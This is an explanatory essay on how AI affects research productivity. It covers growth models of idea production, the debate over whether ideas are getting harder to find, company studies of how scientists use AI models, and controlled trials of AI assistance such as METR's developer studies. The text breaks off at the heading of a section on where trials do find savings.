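# How AI changes the productivity of research, including research on AI itself

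## What research productivity is and how AI could raise it

Research productivity is how much progress a given amount of research effort yields. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids, and its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Language models, AI systems that learn from very large collections of text, summarise papers, suggest hypotheses and write the code that much research relies on. The companies that build these models also use them to build new ones.

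Economists care about research productivity because research accounts for most of the long-run rise in living standards. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) says that US income per person is 18 to 20 times what it was in 1870, after inflation, and attributes the rise mainly to new ways of doing things. A technology that sped up the search for new methods could therefore matter more than one that only made existing work cheaper. How much AI speeds up that search depends on what research consists of and what slows it down.

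### A formula for progress

An idea production function is a formula that gives the rate of progress from research inputs and from the progress already made. The simplest version is

new progress per year = δ × S^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of progress so far, for example the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a field of corn. S is research effort, and δ is a constant that stands for everything else, such as the quality of tools and institutions.

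The exponent λ measures how much progress increases when more people work at the same time. It is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling the effort increases progress by only about 41 per cent.

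The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. It is positive if earlier discoveries help with later ones, and negative if the easy discoveries were made first and the remaining ones are harder. The economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model in effect set φ at 1, so that a constant number of researchers produces the same percentage growth forever and a larger number produces faster growth. In 1995 Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones mentioned above) objected that the number of US researchers had risen a great deal without growth speeding up, and he put φ below 1.

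With φ below 1, past discoveries may still help, but not enough to keep percentage growth going without extra effort. Economists call this diminishing returns to research, meaning that each further advance of, say, ten per cent takes more work than the last. Let β = 1 − φ and λ = 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, and dividing again by S gives research productivity, δ / A^β, which falls as A rises. To keep A growing at a steady percentage rate, effort has to grow at β times that rate.

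### The case of Moore's law

The best-known measurement comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020). Their leading example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate of about 35 per cent a year held for decades, but by 2014 sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

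If research effort in 1971 is set at 1, research productivity falls from 35 to just under 2 (35 divided by 18) over 43 years. That is a fall of about 94 per cent, or 6.5 per cent a year, which halves productivity every decade. Since the transistor count grew roughly a millionfold over the same years, β is about 0.2 and φ about 0.8. Chip designers evidently gained a lot from earlier progress, but each doubling still took about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before.

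Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity across the US economy using total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Growth in total factor productivity slowed from 1.82 per cent a year in the 1930s to 1.01 per cent in 2000–2014, while research effort rose 23-fold. By this measure, research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

The number of "researchers" in these figures is research spending divided by a scientist's wage, not a headcount, as Clancy explains in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD. An industry that spent $20 million in 1950, when a scientist earned $20,000, had 1,000 effective researchers, regardless of how much of the money went on equipment. A laboratory's spending on AI services therefore adds to the count. If a laboratory doubles its budget by buying AI and gets twice the results, each person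 there produces twice as much as without AI (an uplift of two), but research productivity in the economists' sense is unchanged. It rises only if a dollar spent on AI produces more progress than a dollar spent on the laboratory's other inputs.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Much of the dispute over these results is about which unit to use. Clancy gives the example of corn in the US, where agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008 and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That is growth of 1.5 per cent on a yield of 100 bushels, but only 1 per cent on 150, so research productivity fell by a third when measured in percentages but did not fall when measured in bushels.

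Measured research productivity for transistors depends heavily on the choice of unit. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculate that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, rather than a fixed percentage, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over the period in which Bloom and colleagues reported an 18-fold fall. They also point out that the original study is inconsistent, because it counts percentage growth for chips and crops but absolute years of life saved for medicine. Bloom and colleagues replied that steady absolute gains which need ever more research only strengthen the case that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That seems right about growth, but it leaves open whether "ideas", in the ordinary sense of the word, have become scarcer.

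Another objection is that progress comes more from replacing old technologies than from improving them, as when the automobile replaced the horse. Economy-wide figures should capture such replacements, which is why the authors turned to them. But total factor productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to research. Guzey and colleagues note that it shrank between 1973 and 1982, which, taken literally, would mean that American technology got worse over that period.

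In the most detailed recent challenge, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separately examined how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to growth, two steps that the earlier work had joined. They linked patents to Census records of US private-sector firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. The elasticity of patents to research spending within a firm rose from 0.26 to 0.48, so by the end one per cent more spending went with about half a per cent more patents. The link from patents to sales per worker did not weaken. But the growth that remained after allowing for firms' own patents declined from the early 1990s on. One explanation they suggest is that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas.

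*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) reaches a compatible result for US manufacturing: the returns to a firm's research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but rivals made that research obsolete sooner.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents capture only some ideas, and their estimates are correlations. The number of new patents per year can rise while percentage growth stays flat, so part of the conflict with the earlier study again comes from different units. Units can't be the whole explanation, though, because Fort and colleagues also find that the total stock of US patents grew faster over the period.

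Clancy finds wide agreement that, whatever the cause, most technologies have needed growing effort to keep improving at a constant percentage rate. Any gain from AI has to be weighed against that trend. More ideas also don't necessarily lead to more growth. If growth is held back by how ideas spread between firms, an AI system that doubled the number of inventions would not remove that obstacle.

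### Substitutes, complements and bottlenecks

AI could add to research effort, S, raise δ by giving researchers better tools, and change φ, the help that past knowledge gives to new work. Benjamin Jones argues that people can master only a shrinking share of scientific knowledge. He cites a study of papers and patents in which work had less impact the further researchers moved from their previous field, with a steeper penalty in the 2010s than in the 1970s. An AI system trained on work from every field might ease the limit on what people can master, though its errors are hardest to notice where the user is not an expert.

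The gain from any of this depends on how the inputs combine. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is useful only with the other. Imagine an AI laboratory with ten researchers and a computing cluster. An experiment takes one researcher a working week to prepare and interpret, and the cluster can run ten experiments a week. A program that writes code as well as a researcher is a substitute for that researcher's coding. The researchers and the cluster are complements. If the laboratory hires ten more people, they can prepare twenty experiments a week, but the cluster can still run only ten, so the elasticity of results to researchers is zero. The cluster is the bottleneck, which means that other inputs cannot replace it and that it limits results once they are plentiful.

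Real laboratories are less rigid, since researchers can run smaller experiments or choose better ones. Economists disagree about how rigid to assume research is. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) model scientific productivity as the product of four terms, one each for generating questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying them out. They warn that a weak stage lowers the total, but in a product, a tenfold gain in ideas still multiplies the total by ten, however slow the testing. Benjamin Jones favours a stricter model, in which the slowest research tasks increasingly limit overall progress. An AI system that looks transformative in the first model could therefore look modest in the second.

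### Three claims about AI

With these terms it is possible to state separately what people may mean when they say that AI speeds up research.

1. Cheaper tasks: AI reduces the time or cost of particular research tasks, such as reading or coding, without loss of quality.
2. More research labour: AI systems add to the work that human researchers can do, so that a laboratory or a field completes more research, until some other input runs short.
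3. Better AI development: AI improves the process by which developers make AI systems, so that the same human work and computing power lead to more capable successors.

Suppose that each researcher in the ten-person laboratory described earlier spends half the week, two and a half days, on code, and that an AI assistant cuts this to half a day. Coding now takes a fifth of the time, so the claim about tasks holds fully. Each experiment needs three days of a researcher's time instead of five, so the staff could prepare between sixteen and seventeen a week. But the cluster was already full, so it still runs ten a week and the rest wait in a queue. The laboratory completes no more research, so the claim about research labour fails. The claim about AI development fails too, because the laboratory learns nothing extra about how to train AI systems, and its next system arrives no earlier and is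 no better.

One way for the laboratory to get more research done without new machines is to choose better experiments. The assistant frees twenty researcher-days a week, which the staff might spend on this. Ten good experiments can be more valuable than ten mediocre ones, although a count of experiments would not show the difference.

If the cluster could run fourteen experiments a week instead of ten, output would rise by 40 per cent, well short of the fivefold gain in coding. AI would have added to research labour up to the new limit, but AI development would not necessarily have improved. The four additional experiments may be ones that the researchers had earlier rejected as unpromising, and the researchers may learn nothing from them that they can use in the next system. A battery laboratory with spare test equipment is a clearer example, because AI could help it finish far more research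 on batteries without contributing to AI development.

### What would count as evidence

The natural way to test whether AI reduces the time research tasks take is to randomly assign researchers to work with or without it and compare how long they need to produce work of equal quality. The measured time has to include checking and correction, since the time saved on a first draft may go into repairing it. Errors that surface later would also weaken the case that AI saves time. Even a small error rate can do serious damage in research, where one wrong step may ruin a whole project.

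Testing whether AI makes research labour more productive requires counting finished work. The claim would be supported if each researcher produced more tested, usable results with the same equipment, and weakened if tasks got faster but queues for instruments grew and the number of results stayed the same. Older tools seem to have sped up tasks much more than research as a whole. Statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet Benjamin Jones doubts that economics now advances ten times faster, though he admits that nobody has a good measure. Counts of papers or patents are only partly useful because these are intermediate products.

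Evidence on AI development has to come from the systems that developers produce. One possible measure is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Faster improvement in algorithmic efficiency would suggest that AI had raised research productivity, provided that growth in staff and in computing power for experiments could not explain the change. If the old trend continued through years of heavy AI use, that would be evidence against the claim, but not decisive evidence, because diminishing returns might have slowed the trend without AI's help.

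## What scientists use AI for and how much time they say it saves

Companies that sell AI models keep records of how people use them, and in autumn 2026 two of these companies published large studies of their scientific users. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, September 2026), which Google and Google DeepMind produced with the research group MIT FutureTech, covers scientists' use of Google's Gemini language models. (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl wrote a separate paper with a similar title.) *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, November 2026) covers scientists' use of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anthropic has also examined scientists' sessions with its model Claude.

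Usage records show what scientists ask AI for, but not how long the work would have taken without it. Both studies relied on surveys for that, so the time savings they report are scientists' own estimates.

### Who the scientists were

Codreanu and colleagues started with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini and narrowed them down in three steps. First, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) removed conversations about schoolwork or private matters. A filter then kept those linked to the occupations that do most research. Because many people in those occupations are not scientists, another classifier picked out the scientific work, using the OECD's definition of research.

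The study also drew on an inventory of 2,690 specialised models, AI systems built for one scientific purpose, such as predicting protein structures or forecasting the weather. Its survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to Gamble's (2026) interview with Mihai Codreanu, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

The OpenAI study covered a narrower group of 1,819 academic scientists who had applied for ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. That plan, launched in July 2026, gives them free access to the company's latest models. The scientists worked in seven fields, from biology to mathematics, and sent more than 580,000 messages about their research, some of them to Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software. Of these scientists, 251 also answered a survey.

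People who apply for a free AI plan are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, and OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much keener. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* puts weekly use of ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics at 1.3 million people and 8.4 million messages, or between six and seven messages each. The scientists in the study sent about 320 each. If they sent all of these after the plan began in July, they averaged at least 17 a week, more than twice as many. The comparison is loose because OpenAI may not count messages the same way for both figures.

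Google's survey may have a similar bias. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that it recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. About 47 per cent of respondents said they used AI intensively, and 7 per cent said they used it rarely or never. By contrast, Aiken (2026) cites a global survey from 2025 in which 58 per cent of researchers used AI tools at all, up from 37 per cent the year before. Adoption is rising so fast that part of the gap could be due to Google's survey being a year later. Its focus on two rich countries could also explain part of the gap.

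The authors also have an interest in the results. Of the first study's 18 authors, 15 work for or are otherwise affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind. All three authors on the second work for OpenAI, one of them as a paid contractor. OpenAI's *Science* page lists the study under the same date as the company's announcement that it would extend the free plan to 200,000 researchers. The OpenAI study appeared without journal peer review. Still, both studies report findings that a company selling AI would have no reason to invent, including the time scientists lose to checking.

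### Mostly reading and writing

Reading and learning made up 28 per cent of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT, and writing and communication made up 27 per cent, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The remaining 45 per cent covered everything else, including coding, data analysis and the search for ideas. These figures are averages of each scientist's own percentages, so a few very heavy users cannot dominate them.

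Zhicheng Lin, who studies the practice of science at Yonsei University in South Korea, thought scientists still made fairly little use of AI for data and software. He was also surprised that they used it more to speed up and broaden their research than to make their results more accurate. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported his comments in *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026).

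The number of messages is a poor measure of how much work AI does, however. A scientist may send ten short questions while reading one difficult paper, whereas a single request to Codex can produce code that would have taken an afternoon to write. UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* reports that the largest saving scientists named was in coding, which is not one of the two most common uses. They estimated that coding would take almost three times as long without AI, and coming up with ideas twice as long.

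The percentages also depend on software that nobody could fully check. To protect the scientists' privacy, OpenAI sorted the messages automatically and its researchers saw only the resulting categories. If a scientist pasted in a paragraph of a draft and asked what an equation in it meant, the software might count this as reading or as writing, but the combined share for the two would still be 55 per cent. If the software confused writing with developing an idea, that share would change by an unknown amount.

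Chat records also leave out specialised models, which scientists in Google's survey used about as often as coding assistants. Codreanu and colleagues found little overlap between what specialised models and language models do, and they call the two complements. Language models help with general analysis, code and manuscripts. Specialised models predict, simulate and classify, and they produce data that scientists would otherwise have to collect. A biologist might use AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape, then ask Gemini for a script that compares it with a hundred others.

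Scientists are also starting to delegate longer pieces of work to AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. *Conjecture machines*, a Google DeepMind essay on such agents, lists chores that researchers now hand over, including searching the literature, querying databases, running analyses, curating data and drafting grant proposals. The essay is a company's description of its own field and gives no counts, but its examples fit the usage data in that they are all desk work.

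More than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study used ChatGPT to assess other people's manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid its use in peer review, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a report from a Chinese science newspaper.

### Who supplies the ideas

About 68 per cent of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. Scientists counted towards this figure if they sent at least three such messages during the whole study, which is only about 1 per cent of the average participant's total. The practice is therefore widespread among these users, but they may not depend on it.

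In most cases the scientist already had something in mind. 智东西 gives the following breakdown of the messages about ideas:

| What the scientist did | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea | about 36% |
| Supplied a specific question for ChatGPT to work on | about 35% |
| Asked ChatGPT to propose research questions | about 23% |
| Could not be classified | about 6% |

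The division of labor between scientists and AI also depends on the stage of the work. Liao and colleagues found that scientists who were still looking for a direction often asked the AI what to investigate. Once they were working on a research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to improve or criticize it.

Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on research integrity, worries that scientists who take ideas from AI will crowd into the same popular topics. Google's survey offers some support for this, since respondents reported a shift towards safer questions, though they also reported more insights from other fields. Neither study followed the ideas to publication, and Chris Liao calls it an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers and how influential they are. This is a large gap for the formula in the previous section, because more ideas raise the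 rate of progress only if enough of them are worth pursuing.

### What seven hours a week could mean

Scientists in Google's survey said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. Seven hours is 17.5 per cent of a 40-hour week.

Saving seven hours a week would raise output most if the scientist spent the whole week on research and used the freed hours for more research at the same faster pace. In a 40-hour week, work that used to take 40 hours would take 33, so output would rise by about 21 per cent (40/33 ≈ 1.21). In a 50-hour week, the same saving would raise output by about 16 per cent (50/43 ≈ 1.16). If the scientist instead spent the freed hours on tasks that AI does not speed up, the gain in a 40-hour week would be 17.5 per cent (7/40).

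These figures change for researchers who also do other work. If a university scientist teaches for 20 hours and does research for 20, and all seven hours saved come from the research, research productivity rises by 54 per cent (20/13). If the savings come from teaching materials and administration instead, and the scientist spends them on research at the old pace, research time rises from 20 hours to 27, or by 35 per cent. For a full-time researcher, the average answer supports an uplift of at most about 1.2.

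Respondents to the OpenAI survey estimated that they completed research tasks about 1.9 times as fast with AI, at equal quality. This is compatible with saving seven hours a week, because the speedup applies only to the tasks done with AI. A task done 1.9 times as fast takes 53 per cent of the original time. To save seven hours a week at that rate, a scientist would need to use AI on tasks that would otherwise take about 15 hours, and finish them in about eight. If the rest of the week stayed the same, tasks could get almost twice as fast while the week's output grew by a fifth. The samples differ, so this is only a check on whether the numbers can fit together.

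Both numbers depend on how well scientists can judge what their work would have been like without AI. A scientist who has used AI for every script for months has to imagine how long the latest one would have taken by hand and whether it would have been as good. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts that such estimates are worth much. He told *Nature* that people judge their own productivity badly, and that AI enthusiasts are even worse at it. Controlled trials can test this by comparing the time people think they saved with the time measured. Scientists also choose which tasks to give to AI, presumably the ones where it helps most, so the factor of 1.9 would not apply to the work they still do themselves.

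The survey's forecasts are even weaker evidence. Ninety-eight per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, and about half thought that some discoveries would come three to six years earlier than without it. But the respondents had volunteered for an AI plan, so they were likely to be optimistic. In the 2025 survey that Aiken cites, only 22 per cent of US respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

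### Checking the output

Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests on average. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise.

This figure may be higher or lower than the AI's actual error rate. Scientists may ask for clarification of a correct answer, which makes the AI look worse than it is. They may also check a citation in the original paper or fix faulty code by hand, which leaves no trace in the chat. The survey gives a better idea of the time this takes. About 45 per cent of respondents said that they had to spend time checking or correcting answers, and that this limited the tool's value.

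Codreanu told Hall that in Google's survey, 89 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved do not already account for this checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it keeps just over five, and the largest possible gain in a 40-hour week falls from 21 per cent to about 15.

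Checking a result takes much more work in some fields than in others. Codreanu compares a mathematical proof, which can be checked using formal rules, with a prediction of what a protein does, which requires someone to make the protein and test it in a living system.

### More hypotheses than tests

That second kind of checking is itself an experiment, and scientists say work is piling up at the experimental stage. In Google's survey, about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

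Faster desk work does not increase the number of tests a laboratory can run, as with the full computing cluster in the previous section. If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and its staff use AI to come up with fifteen instead of ten, it will have a backlog of sixty untested hypotheses after a year.

The problem is common, but more than half of the respondents did not report a shift to later stages. The answers also don't isolate the effect of AI, since a laboratory that lost a technician or a grant in the same two years would also have a growing backlog. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from a university institute that sells no AI models, likewise describes experimental validation as expensive and slow, and expresses doubt that AI's new results automatically lead to scientific progress.

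When there is a backlog of untested hypotheses, a scientist who uses the seven saved hours to come up with more will add to it. Using the time to run experiments may shorten the backlog, provided that the equipment is free.

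## What controlled trials find

A controlled trial can check the time savings that scientists report, but it first needs a definition of what a task costs.

### What a task costs

The resources required for a research task are the time and money needed to reach a result of a fixed quality. With AI, the time includes writing the request, waiting for the answer, and checking and repairing it, and the money includes both wages and charges for the AI. Quality has to stay fixed because people can finish sooner by doing worse work.

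Suppose a researcher needs an hour to write a script by hand, and 20 minutes to request one from an AI system, wait for it and check it. A usable script saves 40 minutes. If the script is useless and the researcher starts again by hand, the task takes 80 minutes. When a fraction p of the scripts are usable, the average time is 20 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes, which is less than an hour only if p is above one third. More generally, if an attempt with AI takes time a and the work by hand takes time h, trying AI first saves time on average only if p is greater than a/h. Because a includes the time spent checking, an AI system that answers in seconds can still waste time if its answers are slow to check.

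### Why chance has to decide who uses AI

Researchers normally choose which tasks they give to AI, but a randomised controlled trial makes that choice at random. A difference in outcomes can then be attributed to the tool rather than to differences that already existed between the groups, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains in its glossary.

A controlled trial can randomize either which people use AI or which tasks they use it for. If it randomizes tasks, each person works both with and without AI, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out.

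Even a randomized trial covers only the people who agree to take part and the tasks they bring. If someone refuses to work without AI, no trial can measure what AI does for that person. Short trials also don't measure what people learn over months of use, and comparisons of single tasks leave out projects that people would attempt only with AI.

### Experienced programmers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of AI assistance, run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code is public. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Much research depends on similar work, though the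 programmers were not doing scientific research themselves.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that the project's reviewers required. The reviewers applied strict standards for accepting code, which kept quality roughly constant.

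The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI made tasks take 19 per cent longer, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2 to 39 per cent. Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

Outside experts made less accurate predictions than the participants. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

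The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they expected AI to speed up their work, and it slowed them down.

Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. Becker and colleagues labelled 84 hours of usable video in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing the output. They were also idle more often. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote. Some found the work less tiring with AI, which might explain why it felt faster, but the evidence for this explanation is unclear.

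Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the projects. Slowdowns were larger on tasks that the developer knew better. A scientist writing a short script in an unfamiliar programming language is in nearly the opposite position, and Becker and colleagues accept that AI may speed up such work substantially. They cite earlier experiments on artificial, self-contained coding tasks that found speed-ups of 21 and 56 per cent.

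Inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44 per cent of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The small sample is a more serious weakness. By chance, the tasks done with AI were slightly harder, and a statistical correction for difficulty reduced the gap from 34 per cent to 19 per cent. Other estimation methods also showed a slowdown.

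The choice of tasks may also have affected the results. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended projects, where the gain from AI might have been greater.

### A follow-up that people did not want to join

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including AI agents. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable.

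For the returning developers, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. Because both intervals include increases, AI may have slowed either group slightly.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

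A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't change the time for the others. The true saving is 25 per cent (2.5 hours out of 10). If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that benefit, the trial includes seven tasks and the measured saving can be only 14 per cent (1 hour out of 7).

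Other problems arose during the work. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, work without AI looks faster than it is. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis, starts from an overall speed-up of about 6 per cent and reaches about 20 per cent after adding effects for the missing tasks and developers. The author deliberately chose high values for those effects to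 test how much selection could matter, so the 20 per cent figure is not a best guess.

### What technical workers say they gain

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, and published the results in May (METR, 2026). The median respondent estimated a 3x speedup from AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, for example by asking how long they would have needed to deliver work of equal value without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

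Speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), so by that measure the academic is 3.9 times as fast. But without AI the academic would probably not have built the website, and it may add very little to the research.

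Asked about March 2025, the median survey respondent recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times. Developers in the 2025 trial, which ran from February to June, believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. The survey figure is close to what the developers believed but does not match what METR measured. The two groups did different work, and AI may have helped the survey's respondents, but agreement among self-reports is not enough to show that they are right. The respondents put the gain in March 2026 at 2 times and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

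METR lists other reasons for doubt. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may hold unusual views about AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

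Enthusiasts who refuse to work without AI drop out of trials, but they may be especially willing to answer surveys. So trials are likely to understate the average gain from AI, and surveys are likely to overstate it.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI can program entirely on a computer, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested manual work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They wanted to know whether language models could help beginners learn laboratory skills that could be misused, so the participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, rather than working scientists.

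Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet. All participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks, three of which made up a core sequence. The researchers had preregistered completion of that sequence as their main measure, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

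Four people with AI completed the sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). These are too few successes to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues also combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial did not establish one. The estimate compares success rates, so it cannot be compared with the developers'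 time savings.

People with AI tended to get further before they stopped. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The AI group also succeeded at one of the five tasks about six days earlier on average, but not significantly earlier at the other four.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

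### Reproducing published results

One of the most informative trials on researchers' own work is *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results of a published social science paper from the original data and code, look for errors in the code, and propose further tests of the findings.

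Some teams worked without AI, and others used ChatGPT as they liked. In the "AI-led" teams, people had to leave the work to ChatGPT and could not read the paper or the code themselves.

| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found, average | Minor errors found, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

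AI-assisted teams did not reproduce the results significantly faster than human teams, and they found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect a paper's conclusions. Even if they had finished sooner, they would not have done work of the same quality in less time. Yet in later group interviews, members of AI-assisted teams said that AI had sped up the work.

Nearly all the human teams succeeded at the reproduction task, so AI had little room to raise the success rate. The events took place between February and November 2024 and used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37 per cent as a lower bound on what a purpose-built system could do.

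Reproducing a single economics paper costs about $365 on average, so an automatic first pass that works for a third of papers could be useful, but only if the system runs without people. In the trial, researchers still operated the AI in the AI-led teams, and those teams were slower than the others.

### Feedback on papers and reviews

Two much larger experiments tested AI as a critic. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 peer reviews at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, for AI feedback on vague, mistaken or rude comments. Reviewers updated 26.6 per cent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 per cent of the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which judged the updated reviews clearer and more informative than the originals.

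Producing the feedback took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review. It improved the quality of the reviews, but there is no evidence that it saved reviewers time. It probably took them longer, since they had to read the feedback and those who made changes wrote 80 more words on average.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 31,020 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and emailed AI feedback on about half of them to their authors. Within a month, the number of revisions was 12.55 per cent higher than in the control group. Because few authors revise a preprint in a given month, this amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effect was concentrated among early-career authors and those outside English-speaking countries, who may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments. The control group received no email,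 so the reminder, rather than the feedback, might have prompted some of the revisions. Wang and colleagues doubt this, partly because the revisions tended to concern content more than wording.

### Where trials do find savings

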